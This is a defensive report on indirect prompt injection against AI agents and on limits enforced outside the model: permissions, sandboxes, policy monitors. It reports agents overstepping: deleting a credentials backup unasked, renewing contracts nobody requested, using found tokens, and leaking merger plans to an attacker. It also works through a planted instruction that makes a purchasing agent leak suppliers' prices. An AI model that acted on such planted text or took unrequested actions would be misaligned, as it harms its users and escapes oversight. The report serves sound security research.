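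Gray Swan, an AI security company, held a public competition for human attackers with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants could see the agent's conversation, read its response and try again. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer.

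By this count, success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The harmful action alone was more common, at about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1% to 3% for the most robust models. These higher figures matter for leaks, because the data has gone whether or not the user finds out. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants broke every model at least once, and that capability alone did not explain the differences between models.

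The rates per attempt also do not show how many tasks were vulnerable. Participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn, because participants knew more about the agent than a real attacker usually would. But every harmful action in the competition was clearly against the user's wishes. The researchers did not test actions that fit the user's task more closely, which they left for future work, and the upper bound may not hold for those.

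Newer models resist attacks of this kind better. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) relays results from a Gray Swan benchmark with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Attacks on Opus 5 had a 0.2% chance of succeeding in one attempt and a 2.0% chance over 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance over 15 attempts was 20.0%.

Automated attackers have improved too. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find injections. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human attackers succeeded in only a small share of the same scenarios. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train later models, and GPT-5.6 Sol now gives way to only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections (those in the user's own input).

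The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave way 20.0% of the time in Gray Swan's benchmark. The tests differ in several ways, including the kind of injection, but retries alone don't explain the gap. If each attempt had a 0.05% chance of success, 15 independent attempts would produce at least one success less than 1% of the time. A model that resists the attacker it was trained against may not resist other attackers as well.

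Reflection's Beam shows a similar contrast. The fixed message succeeded against it about 3% of the time. Gray Swan also tested Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that makes up to 200 attempts per scenario. Reflection AI reports that single attempts rarely worked for indirect injection and several other kinds of attack, but that a persistent search could succeed in most scenarios. Shade had trained against Claude models, so the result isn't a fair way to rank Beam against them.

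### The case for limits outside the model

These results support the case for limits that don't depend on the model's judgement. An agent that compares suppliers' quotes has to read them, so the company can't keep untrusted text away from it. The model will resist most planted instructions, but probably not all, and an attacker who fails can usually try again easily. Once a supplier has learned its competitors' prices, the buyer can't undo the leak. If one success can cause lasting harm, something other than the model needs to be able to stop the data from leaving.

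Attempts against Opus 4.5 in the competition succeeded 0.5% of the time. If attempts are independent, as in the earlier retry calculation for Willison's 95% figure, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. It passes 50% at the 139th attempt.

Real attempts are not independent, however. In the competition, Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 324 per scenario. If each had had the same independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one attempt would have succeeded in about 80% of the scenarios, or around 30 of the 37, but this happened in only 13. Participants spread their effort unevenly, which explains some of the difference, but some scenarios were probably also much harder than others. The measured rate for Opus 5 was also lower than independence would predict. With a 0.2% chance per attempt, at least one of 15 independent attempts would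 succeed about 3% of the time, but the measured figure was 2.0%.

So 63% is probably too high for a typical target and too low for a weak one. That figure is also based on the attacker sending every attempt to the victim, but someone with an account on the same product could search for a working text in private and send only that. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had broken the more robust models, at least half worked again on the same model. The attacks that broke Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. An attacker who already has a working text may therefore need only a few attempts.

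### What a near-zero result shows

The best reply to this argument is that recent models resist nearly every attack in the tests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was never hijacked in Reflection AI's 1,509 attacked runs, and no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with safeguards switched on. If models continue to improve, restrictions that slow legitimate work may eventually do more harm than the leaks they prevent.

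The Opus 5 result supports this reply less than it appears to, because the zero rate depends on two additional layers of protection, according to The Decoder. One of them blocks dangerous actions before they run, so the result is partly evidence for limits outside the model. Without these safeguards, the rate was 3.7%, as noted above.

The DeepSeek result comes from the model alone, and it shows that a well-known attack no longer works on that model in that software. The crude injections that Google found on the public web would probably fail too. This is progress because it forces attackers to work harder.

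Even a score of zero has a margin of error. If the 949 AgentDojo-based cases were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. For 129 scenarios, the limit is about 2.3%. But the 949 cases are not a random sample. They put one message into many settings, so adding more cases of this kind would narrow the margin only for that message. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns of a similar problem in red teaming, where a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated. He reports that training on more attacks even left agents easier to hijack.

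The lower the success rate falls against attackers who adapt, the more the reply weakens the case for outside limits. If each attempt independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed is 0.2%, which many companies could reasonably accept for routine data. At the 0.2% per attempt measured for Opus 5, that chance rises to 33%.

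## Restricting what an agent is permitted to do

Restricted permissions limit what an agent can do even if the model follows every instruction it reads. The hard part is deciding how much to withhold, because an agent with too few permissions can't finish its work.

### Least privilege and three ways to exceed it

The principle of least privilege, which dates from the 1970s, holds that a program should have only the authority it needs for its present function. Developers can often determine what ordinary software needs before it runs, but an agent chooses its commands, arguments and targets as it goes. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) therefore reapplies the principle at every action.

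An agent can have more tools than its task requires. The purchasing agent, for example, has a tool for filling in suppliers' forms, though comparing three quotes doesn't require one.

An agent can also have too much access through a single tool. *PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues) traces this to the way web services delegate access. Under OAuth, a widely used standard, a user authorises a type of operation, such as transferring money, even if the task implied only a transfer of $100 to Bob.

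An agent with suitable tools can still have too much freedom to act without being asked. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a casual request to tidy a directory of five files, two of which were rubbish and one of which was an old backup of credentials. Three of the four coding agents deleted the backup, although there was no attacker. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount are within its limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract.

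Removing tools and narrowing the remaining ones addresses the first two excesses. It helps less with the third, because an agent that tidies a directory must be able to delete files. OWASP includes these problems in its list of risks for language-model applications, under "Excessive Agency".

### Why a user's rights are too broad for one task

Companies usually give people access by role, because working out what each person needs for each task would take too long. A purchasing employee gets all the access the job might require in a year. An agent using the same account has all of that access during a task that takes a few minutes.

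Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that companies no longer need this compromise for agents, because an agent's task arrives as text that software can read. Noyan tested the idea on 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each of the 15 possible permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company, had a weight from 1 to 3 according to its risk. A small language model, separate from the agent, read each task and predicted which permissions it needed.

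Limits based on the department removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure compared with granting all 15 permissions. Adding the predictions raised this to 84.4%. Noyan points out that the measure is flawed because it also counts the removal of permissions that the task needed. The predictions withheld at least one needed permission in 21% of tasks, above the 10% that Noyan had set as the most a company could accept. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general model, withheld needed permissions in only 11% of tasks, but it granted unnecessary ones more often.

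*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that developers are tempted to provide a broad set of tools and credentials from the start because people value agents for their flexibility. The frameworks used to build agents can make this worse. According to *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), common frameworks don't separate making a tool available from authorising its use.

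### Narrower tools, credentials and networks

A developer can restrict a tool's arguments as well as its availability. Instead of a general form-filling tool, the purchasing agent could have a tool for delivery enquiries that accepts only a product number and a date. The agent couldn't use this tool to submit a page of competitors' prices. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends several further limits, including on how much of a tool's output returns to the model and how much authority an agent can pass to a sub-agent.

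Read-only access prevents an agent from changing or deleting records. It would not have helped in the purchasing example, because the agent only read the contracts. OpenAI also warns that a connector that is read-only today may gain write access after an update, so this protection can lapse without anyone noticing.

Short-lived credentials limit how long access lasts. In the arrangement OpenAI describes, the user's request creates a token for the task, and software exchanges it for a credential that works only for a particular resource and action and soon expires. The model doesn't see the credential, so it can't reveal it. A credential like this might have limited the damage in the Cline case, where someone used a leaked credential to publish software. But the purchasing agent's leak would be over before the credential expired. Limiting the credential's scope would help there, because a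 credential for the quotes folder doesn't open the archive. Stopping a task doesn't necessarily cancel credentials it has already obtained, so a company that discovers a leak has to revoke them separately.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what every program the agent runs can do. The restrictions in *Permission Denied* (2026) cover which network addresses a program can reach, which files it can use and which system privileges it has. The operating system enforces them, so they apply regardless of what the model decides. The paper tested 12 coding agents under several levels of restriction and reports that the effects on success and cost differed between models.

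Network limits matter most for preventing leaks. An agent that has no email tool but can run commands and reach any address could write a short script to send the data. If the purchasing agent's sandbox blocked everything outside the company, the agent couldn't reach the supplier's portal. But if the employee wants it to ask about delivery, the portal has to be on the list of allowed addresses, and the agent could then send a page of prices there as well as a question. Sandboxes can also have gaps, as the shared service between ChatGPT's containers showed.

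### Filtering what the model receives

Some developers tell the model in its instructions what each user may see. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, an article from Help Net Security, reports advice against this from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They note that a model may ignore such instructions, or someone may persuade it to. They advise companies to apply the user's permissions in the search itself, so that results the user may not see never reach the model. *SoK* warns that without such a filter, an agent's search can return documents that the user has no right to open.

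Filtering data by the user's access rights stops an agent from leaking what its user can't see. The purchasing employee can see all four contracts, so a filter based only on the employee's rights would let them through. A filter based on the task could leave out the archive. If the employee only wanted to know when the current contracts end, the filter could return the dates without the prices, so the model would have no prices to leak.

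Filtering can remove relevant information. An agent that receives two of a company's four contracts may report that the company has only two. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) is a benchmark for agents whose authorisation limits the evidence they can use.

### Agent Origin Sets in Chrome

Google's Chrome browser can run an agent that uses websites for the user. Browsers keep websites apart, so a page from one site can't read the user's bank account in another tab. An agent weakens this protection because it works across sites, often while the user is logged in. If hijacked, it could carry data from one site to another.

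Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a design called Agent Origin Sets, which limits the sites an agent can use for a task. An origin is roughly a single website. The design works as follows:

1. The planning model proposes the origins it wants to use for the user's task.
2. A gating function decides which of them are relevant. It doesn't receive content from the web, so a web page can't give it instructions directly.
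3. Approved origins go into one of two sets. The agent can read from read-only origins, and can also click and type on read-writable ones.
4. Chrome hides other origins from the model. If an approved page contains an advert from an unapproved site, the model doesn't receive the advert.
5. When the planner wants to visit a new origin, a variant of the User Alignment Critic, Chrome's action checker, first checks that it is relevant. The same check applies if a page tries to move to a new origin on its own.
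6. If the model generates a web address itself, a fixed rule allows the address only if it is already known and public.

The rule about addresses is needed because an address can carry data. An agent could add a price to the end of a supplier's web address, and the supplier would receive the price as soon as the browser requested the page. An address that was already public can't contain a price that the agent has just read.

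Google had built only part of this design when it announced the plan on 8 December 2025. Parker writes that the first version tracked only the read-writable set, so it did not yet separate reading from writing. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) describes Chrome as extending its older protections by limiting agents to origins relevant to the task, but does not mention a separate read-only set. Neither post gives a success rate for attacks against these limits.

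Suppose the purchasing agent worked in Chrome and the contract archive were a website. If the task were only to compare quotes, the gating function should reject the archive. The supplier's text can't reach the function, but it can lead the planner to propose checking existing contracts, which could look relevant to buying equipment. If the employee had asked the agent to compare the quotes with existing contracts and to ask the supplier about delivery, the archive would belong in the read-only set and the supplier's portal would be read-writable. The design would not block the leak in that case, because it allows data to pass from readable origins to writable ones.

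### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a list much like Willison's lethal trifecta into a rule for developers. Within a single session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Property C is broader than the last item on Willison's list because it includes actions such as deleting a file. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to validate them in another reliable way.

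Meta uses an email assistant to show how a developer might remove each property. Without A, the assistant reads only messages from trusted senders. Without B, it runs in a test environment with no real data. Without C, it can send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

The rule is harder to apply to a task that needs all three. Suppose the employee asks the purchasing agent to compare the quotes with the company's current contracts and to ask the suppliers about delivery dates. The quotes are untrusted, the contracts are private, and the questions must go outside the company. Trusting the suppliers wouldn't help, because the harmful request comes from one of them.

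Meta allows an agent to change its properties partway through a session, which would work here. The agent could start without access to the archive, read the quotes and ask about delivery. It would then permanently lose the ability to communicate before opening the contracts. The supplier's request would still be in the model's input, but the agent could not submit anything to the portal. The developer would also have to close less obvious channels, such as the automatically loaded content that EchoLeak used.

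Suppose the employee wants the agent to tell a supplier when the current contract ends. The agent has to read the contract to write the message, so it can't give up communication before reading it. Sending the message from a new session would help only if something limited what the first session could pass on. A field that accepts only a single date would do this, but a free-text note could also carry the prices. Under Meta's rule, most messages that depend on private documents therefore still need human approval.

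Meta acknowledges that users may approve a warning without reading it, and that approval works poorly for background tasks. It presents the rule as an addition to least privilege. The post reports no tests of the rule and supports it only by reasoning about how attacks work.

### Progent: permissions from the user's request

Writing a separate set of permissions for every task would take a company too much work, so *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write them. The model receives the user's request and the list of tools, and writes rules about which tool calls the agent may make and with which arguments. It does this before the agent starts, when it has read no untrusted content. Ordinary software then checks each tool call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.

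The agent may learn during the task that it needs something else. If a user asks it to carry out a list of jobs in an email, for example, it can't know which tools the jobs require until it has read the email. The rule-writing model can therefore propose changes as new information arrives. It may have read an injection by then, so Progent doesn't rely on its judgement alone. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current rules P allow, and P′ is the proposed replacement, a solver checks whether

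A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Progent applies new rules automatically if they allow nothing that the old ones didn't. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of changes were expansions.

Shi and colleagues compared several ways of handling expansions. GPT-4o was the agent and also wrote the rules. Without Progent, 39.9% of attacks succeeded.

| How Progent handles changes to the rules | Attack success on AgentDojo |
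|---|---|
| The first set of rules stays in force | 2.5% |
| Software refuses every expansion | Below 1.0% |
| Software accepts every expansion | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

The agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. A simpler defence, which removed whole tools that the task didn't seem to need, was less secure and let the agent complete fewer tasks because it did not check the arguments passed to tools. On ASB, another benchmark for attacks on agents, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%.

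*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent depends on correct rules, and that hostile text in a tool's results may lead it to relax them. This is a fair criticism of the setting that accepts every expansion of permissions, but Shi and colleagues used that setting as a worst case for their main results, and attack success was still only 1.0%.

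A more serious limitation is that AgentDojo's attacker tasks usually have nothing to do with what the user asked for. An attacker who wants a security code emailed to them needs a tool call that the user's request gives no reason to allow, so rules based on the request should block it. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the minimum permissions the task requires. Most of the successful attacks on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools for the task.

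In the purchasing example, the initial rules would probably allow the agent to read the three quotes and write a document. Searching the archive and submitting the form would both require expanding those rules, so a setting that refuses expansions would stop the leak. But if the employee asks the agent to send a supplier the contract's end date, the rules have to allow a message to that supplier. In Shi and colleagues' example, a rule limits who can receive a message but not its text. A similar rule here would allow the agent to include the prices.

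### Training the model to use less authority

Tu and Tu train a model to limit its own use of authority instead of restricting it with rules. For each of 2,000 tasks, they set in advance how much authority was sufficient in six respects, including changing data, reaching outside the environment and reading secrets. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on 1,500 of the tasks, rewarding it for completing the task and penalizing it for using more authority than the task needed. The trained model receives no list of permissions and must choose how much authority to use at each step.

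On the 500 tasks held back from training, the share of runs in which the model completed the task without excess authority rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. The share that succeeded but used excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. Most of the first improvement came from completing more tasks, since there were 988 more successful runs without excess authority but only 109 fewer with it. Tu and Tu also chose the best of three training runs, which reached nearly 98% on a smaller set of tasks, while the other two reached about 86%.

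The improvement carried over poorly to tests that other researchers had designed. One of these, ToolPrivBench, measures how often a model chooses a more powerful tool than it needs. Training barely changed the rate, from 45.2% to 45.0%. Further training on similar tasks lowered it to 38.05%. Some of the training tasks included planted instructions, but the study didn't report a separate attack success rate, so its results can't be compared directly with Progent's. Tu and Tu recommend using their method in addition to sandboxes and permission checks, since a trained model can still choose the wrong action. In the purchasing example, training might make the agent less likely to search the archive, but the agent would still be able to.

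### Can models tell which permissions a task needs?

Progent relies on a model's ability to infer permissions, which AuthBench tests directly. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) gave models 120 realistic terminal tasks and asked them to state which files the agent should be able to read, write or execute for each one. People had reviewed the correct permissions, and automatic checks tested whether the task and an attack would succeed under the permissions the model chose.

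Leading models often left out permissions that the task required while also granting unnecessary or sensitive ones. Making a model more cautious would therefore reduce the excess permissions but leave out more of the required ones. Giving models more time to reason didn't help. Each model made its own kind of mistake more consistently, with some granting too much and others too little.

Splitting the choice of permissions into two steps reduced attack success for every model tested. The model first simulated the task to find everything it might need, then reviewed each permission and removed those it couldn't justify. For models that had granted too few permissions, this also raised success on tasks involving sensitive files by up to 15.8%.

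These results look worse than Progent's, but the problems differ. AgentDojo has a limited set of clearly described tools, and Shi and colleagues let the agent use non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task. A terminal gives access to many files, and it may not be clear from the request which ones a program will open.

A task may also have more than one minimal set of permissions, each enough for the task and none contained in another. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. It found more than one minimal set for about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft 365 data, and for 3.2% of tasks on Google's services. Someone then has to decide which set's unneeded access is less dangerous. Microsoft's own scale is a poor guide, because it gives the same level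 to a grant that reaches 11 endpoints (the separate operations a service offers) and one that reaches 355.

### When a task needs both reading and sending

If the employee wants the agent to tell a supplier when the current contract ends, the agent needs permission to read the contract and to email the supplier. These permissions also let it send the supplier the prices in the contract. Removing either permission would prevent that leak, but it would also stop the agent from doing the task.

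*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) points out that each call can be permitted even when the evidence for it is out of date or of unknown origin. OpenAI advises companies to review permissions in combination as well as one at a time.

A company could forbid certain combinations of permissions altogether. Noyan tested such bans without the model that predicts what each task needs. In the three departments where the bans had an effect, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted exposure but blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks. Noyan concluded that such bans need finer-grained permissions and must be enforced while the agent is working.

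The predictions were also weakest for reading and sending. Unnecessary permission to read databases and to send external email accounted for 51% of the remaining weighted risk. When Noyan replaced the prediction for external email with a fixed list of approved recipients, the permissions became more accurate overall. But in the purchasing example, the list would have to include the supplier, because the employee has asked the agent to write to the supplier.

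## Enforcing rules on each action from outside the model

When a task needs permission both to read contracts and to write to suppliers, the company needs a rule about how the agent may use the two permissions together.

### Plan, permission and policy

A plan is what the agent intends to do, its permissions determine what it is technically able to do, and a policy sets what it may do in particular circumstances. After reading the third quote, the purchasing agent plans to complete the supplier's compatibility check. Its permissions let it open the contract archive and submit forms to suppliers. A policy could forbid it from telling one supplier what another charges, which would block the submission without changing the agent's plan or permissions.

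Xiang and colleagues write a policy as a function π that depends on a step and the history before it. If π(eₜ) = 1, the policy allows step eₜ in its current context. In one example, an agent may start a money transfer only if the recipient is a verified contact. They also count least-privilege rules as policies, so permissions and policies overlap. Progent's rules from the previous section, for instance, grant permissions but apply to every tool call. The useful difference is that a policy can depend on what has already happened during the task.

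### The reference monitor

A reference monitor is ordinary software that sits between the agent and its tools and applies the policy. It must check every consequential action and allow or block it before it takes effect, and the agent must be unable to change the monitor or its rules. A program that read the log an hour later might detect the purchasing agent's leak, but the supplier would already have the prices.

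Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a monitor called FORGE. It handles a tool call as follows:

1. FORGE intercepts the call and holds it.
2. It gathers facts about the call: the tool and its arguments, the identity behind the request, and the earlier messages and results that may have influenced it.
3. It evaluates the policy. If any rule denies the call, FORGE blocks it, even if another rule allows it. If no rule applies, FORGE uses a default that the operator has chosen.
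4. It releases the call, or returns the reason for the refusal so that the agent can try another way.

FORGE treats the model as a component that might attempt anything, so it doesn't need to recognise an injection. An action that the policy denies will never run, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant action and its record of events is accurate.

The first condition is hard to meet fully. If an agent writes a program that opens its own network connection, data may leave without passing through FORGE. Similarly, in EchoLeak, the data left when the user's software automatically loaded content. Palumbo and colleagues also exclude policies that let an agent tamper with the monitor. For example, a coding agent allowed to edit its own policy file could delete a rule.

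### Rules in a prompt

Many companies put rules in the agent's prompt instead, or in a file that a coding agent reads before it starts work, but nothing forces the model to follow them.

Palumbo and colleagues compared the two approaches with an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini. They asked it to summarise an outside document and email the summary, but the document contained an injection posing as a mandatory compliance audit. When only a prompt forbade leaks, the agent sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE enforcing the rules, no data leaked in any trial, and the agent still completed a harmless version of the task. These results show that a prompt can fail, but five trials of one attack on a small model are not enough to estimate how often prompts fail.

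*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, November 2026) reports a larger experiment with a one-page rules file for coding agents. Dhuri tested Claude Code, Codex CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model at four boundaries: a service that refused a request, a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction to post an access token, and a planted software package. Each agent ran with the rules file, with no file, and with a neutral file of about the same length. At the first three boundaries, Dhuri used a gate, a simple monitor that blocked a fixed list of requests.

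Agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate: 3 of the 45 without the file and 2 of the 45 with it. All five were OpenCode runs, and the gate blocked every forbidden request.

The experiment could not establish whether the rules file changes what an agent does at these three boundaries. Dhuri had planned to run the agents both with and without the gate, but a script error put every run with the rules file or with no file behind the gate, so no forbidden request could have succeeded in those runs. Only the 45 runs with the neutral file were ungated, and a forbidden request reached the service in 7 of them. The planted package had no gate in any condition, and no agent added it in the 30 runs with the rules file or with no file. Each condition had only 15 runs per boundary, below the minimum of 20 that Dhuri had set for a verdict.

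The file seems to have had some influence. Without it, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the repository in all five runs of the destructive-shortcut test. With the file, no found token reached the service, though the gate blocked one attempt. In a separate set of coding tasks, the file lowered Codex CLI's score on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, because the agent applied one rule more widely than the tests required. The scores of the other three agents in that part of the study changed by less than 2.5 points.

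A rules file can therefore change what an agent does, but how depends on the agent's interpretation of the file. Dhuri cites an earlier study of ContextCov, a tool that turns the rules in such files into checks outside the model. Agents followed the rules 88.3% of the time with these checks in place, compared with 67.0% when the rules appeared only in the prompt. But a gate stops only the requests that somebody thought to list.

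### Three rules for the purchasing agent

The company could give its monitor these three rules:

```
ORDER RULE (looks at a single call)
    deny if the tool is place_order

ADDRESS RULE (looks at the arguments of a call)
    deny if the tool is submit_form
        and the address is not on the list of approved suppliers

HISTORY RULE (looks at earlier steps)
    deny if the tool is submit_form or send_email
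        and the recipient is outside the company
        and the agent has opened the contract archive
```

The order rule doesn't stop the leak, because the agent never places an order. The company could forbid `submit_form` altogether, but then the agent couldn't ask about a delivery date.

The address rule doesn't stop the leak either, because the supplier has to be on the approved list for the agent to send it any questions. A stricter rule could search the form for the word "confidential", but the agent's summary may not contain it. Neither the order rule nor the address rule takes into account that the agent opened four contracts a few steps earlier.

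The history rule does, so the monitor blocks the submission without having to identify who planted the request or recognise a price on the page.

The history rule also blocks messages that contain nothing from the contracts. If the agent opens a contract to check a warranty and then tries to ask a supplier about delivery, the monitor blocks the question, though it would have allowed the same question before the agent opened the contract. The rule also stops the agent from telling a supplier when the current contract ends, even if the employee asked it to.

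Designers must also decide how long the monitor keeps its record of the agent's actions. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* that a permanent record produces false alarms, because a web search made for one request can make an unrelated later request look like an attack. But if the monitor clears its record while the model keeps its memory, an instruction planted during one request could take effect during the next without the monitor detecting the connection. Their system, SEAgent, clears both after each request, then restores only the earlier items that the new request needs, along with the record of where they came from.

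FORGE can make history rules more selective by recording which events may have influenced which others. One of its example rules denies an action if all of these are true:

- The action sends something outside the organisation.
- Untrusted content may have influenced it, directly or through earlier steps.
- Sensitive data may have influenced it in the same way.

This would let the purchasing agent send a supplier the end date if it had read the contract but no quotes or other untrusted content. Once the agent has read both, the rule is hardly more selective than the history rule above. FORGE assumes that everything earlier in the conversation may have influenced each new model output, so the contracts count as an influence on every later message. The record is more useful when several agents work in parallel, because an agent that never received anything derived from the contracts can still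 write to suppliers.

History rules can also require an event to happen before an action is allowed. Palumbo and colleagues tested one such rule on a group of agents that look up drug labels for medical research. Each agent needed a supervisor's approval before using the US Food and Drug Administration's database. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 trials. With it, they made none and still answered every question correctly.

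### How context changes a decision

Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, sets out what a monitor should do with the context it accumulates, which includes the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and the data it has read. AARM is a specification for others to build to, so it offers a way to classify decisions rather than evidence that the approach works. It divides actions into four categories:

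| Category | What the monitor does | Errico's example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Blocks the action in every context | Sending data to a known malicious site |
| Context-dependent deny | Allows the action unless the context conflicts with the user's request | Emailing someone outside the organisation just after reading customers' personal data |
| Context-dependent allow | Blocks the action unless the context shows that the user wanted it | Deleting database records after the user asked to "clean up my test data" |
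| Context-dependent defer | Suspends the action until more information is available | Changing credentials outside the usual maintenance window |

The purchasing agent's form submission would be a context-dependent deny. The monitor would let the agent submit a question about delivery if the agent had read only the quotes. It would block a submission made after the agent had opened the contracts, because the employee asked for a comparison, not an exchange of information with a supplier.

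A user's request doesn't always make clear what they wanted. In Anthropic's example from the first section, an agent asked to "clean up old branches" tried to delete some that the user may have wanted to keep. A monitor that treated the request as clear evidence of intent would have allowed the deletion. Deferring to a person would have been safer, but a monitor that did so for every ambiguous action would interrupt people constantly. Deciding whether an action fits a request often requires a model's judgement, which the section on scoring covers.

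### Results from three systems

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent and a fixed attack. In the runs below, the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Defence added to the reminder | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Removing tools the task doesn't seem to need | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
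| FORGE with a provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| FORGE with a strict information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The strict policy forbids consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted content, and also stops confidential data from going to unauthorised recipients. The provenance policy checks whether the user asked for the action's effect and whether its target comes from an acceptable source, so it can allow an action even after the agent has read untrusted content. FORGE had blocked most of the attacks that still counted as successes in the FORGE rows, because AgentDojo scores some attacks by the tool calls the agent attempts, even if they never run. When Palumbo and colleagues left out attacks that FORGE had fully blocked, the attack success rate was 0.2% with the provenance policy. The remaining attacks worked through the agent's final answer, which FORGE did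 not check.

The provenance policy greatly reduced attacks but lowered task completion by about 21 points when nobody was attacking. This would be a poor trade for routine work, though it might be acceptable for an agent that handles confidential contracts. GPT-4o is also an old model, and several current models resist AgentDojo's well-known attacks almost completely. The same policy would prevent fewer of those attacks on them but would still block some legitimate work.

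A policy that closely matches the work can instead increase task success. Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on simulated customer service without attacks, using Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. When FORGE blocked a mistaken booking or refund, the agent received the reason and could correct the mistake. The median decision took less than a millisecond.

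SEAgent is a mandatory access control system, so its rules apply to every agent whether or not it cooperates. It keeps a graph of how information moves between users, agents, tools and databases, and looks for forbidden paths. One rule blocks the agent from sending any email after it has read highly sensitive personal data. After the agent has read unverified external content, another rule blocks any action of moderate or high sensitivity that changes something.

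On AgentDojo, 39.14% of attacks succeeded against an agent without a defence, and none succeeded with SEAgent. Ji and colleagues measured false positives on a different benchmark, API-Bank, where SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks, both from the group that used three or more tools (5.13% of that group). The API-Bank results don't show how much legitimate work SEAgent would block on AgentDojo. FORGE's strict policy, which also restricts what an agent can do after reading untrusted content, let the agent complete only a third of the tasks.

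SEAgent's email rule would miss the purchasing agent's leak because the agent used a web form and the contracts held commercial data, not personal data. The rule about external content might catch it, but only if the company had classified the tool that opens the quotes as a source of unverified external material. The company might not classify a tool that way if it reads files from the company's own folder. SEAgent allows an action if no rule matches it.

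*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the limits from records of an agent's past work, including the order of its tool calls and the source of each argument. For example, users rarely ask an email agent to forward a message and then delete it, so an agent that does this may be hiding what it did. Agent-Sentry allows actions that resemble past legitimate ones and blocks those that resemble attacks. If an action is unclear, the system checks whether its sensitive arguments are familiar and come from trusted sources. It passes actions that remain doubtful to a language model.

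In tests on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs. The 94.3% covers only injections that had already worked, so it can't be compared directly with the attack success rates above.

Learned limits are probably weakest when a leak resembles normal work. If buyers often have the purchasing agent open a contract and then send the supplier its end date, a leak that uses the same sequence of tool calls will look familiar. The limits may also block a legitimate request because it is new. Agent-Sentry relies partly on the agent's own account of where each argument came from, which Sequeira and colleagues do not fully trust. They designed Agent-Sentry for agents with a specific job, whose past work is a better guide than a general assistant's would be.

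### Who writes the policy

Perfect enforcement can still allow a leak if the policy is wrong. FORGE, for example, guarantees only that the agent will comply with the rules it was given.

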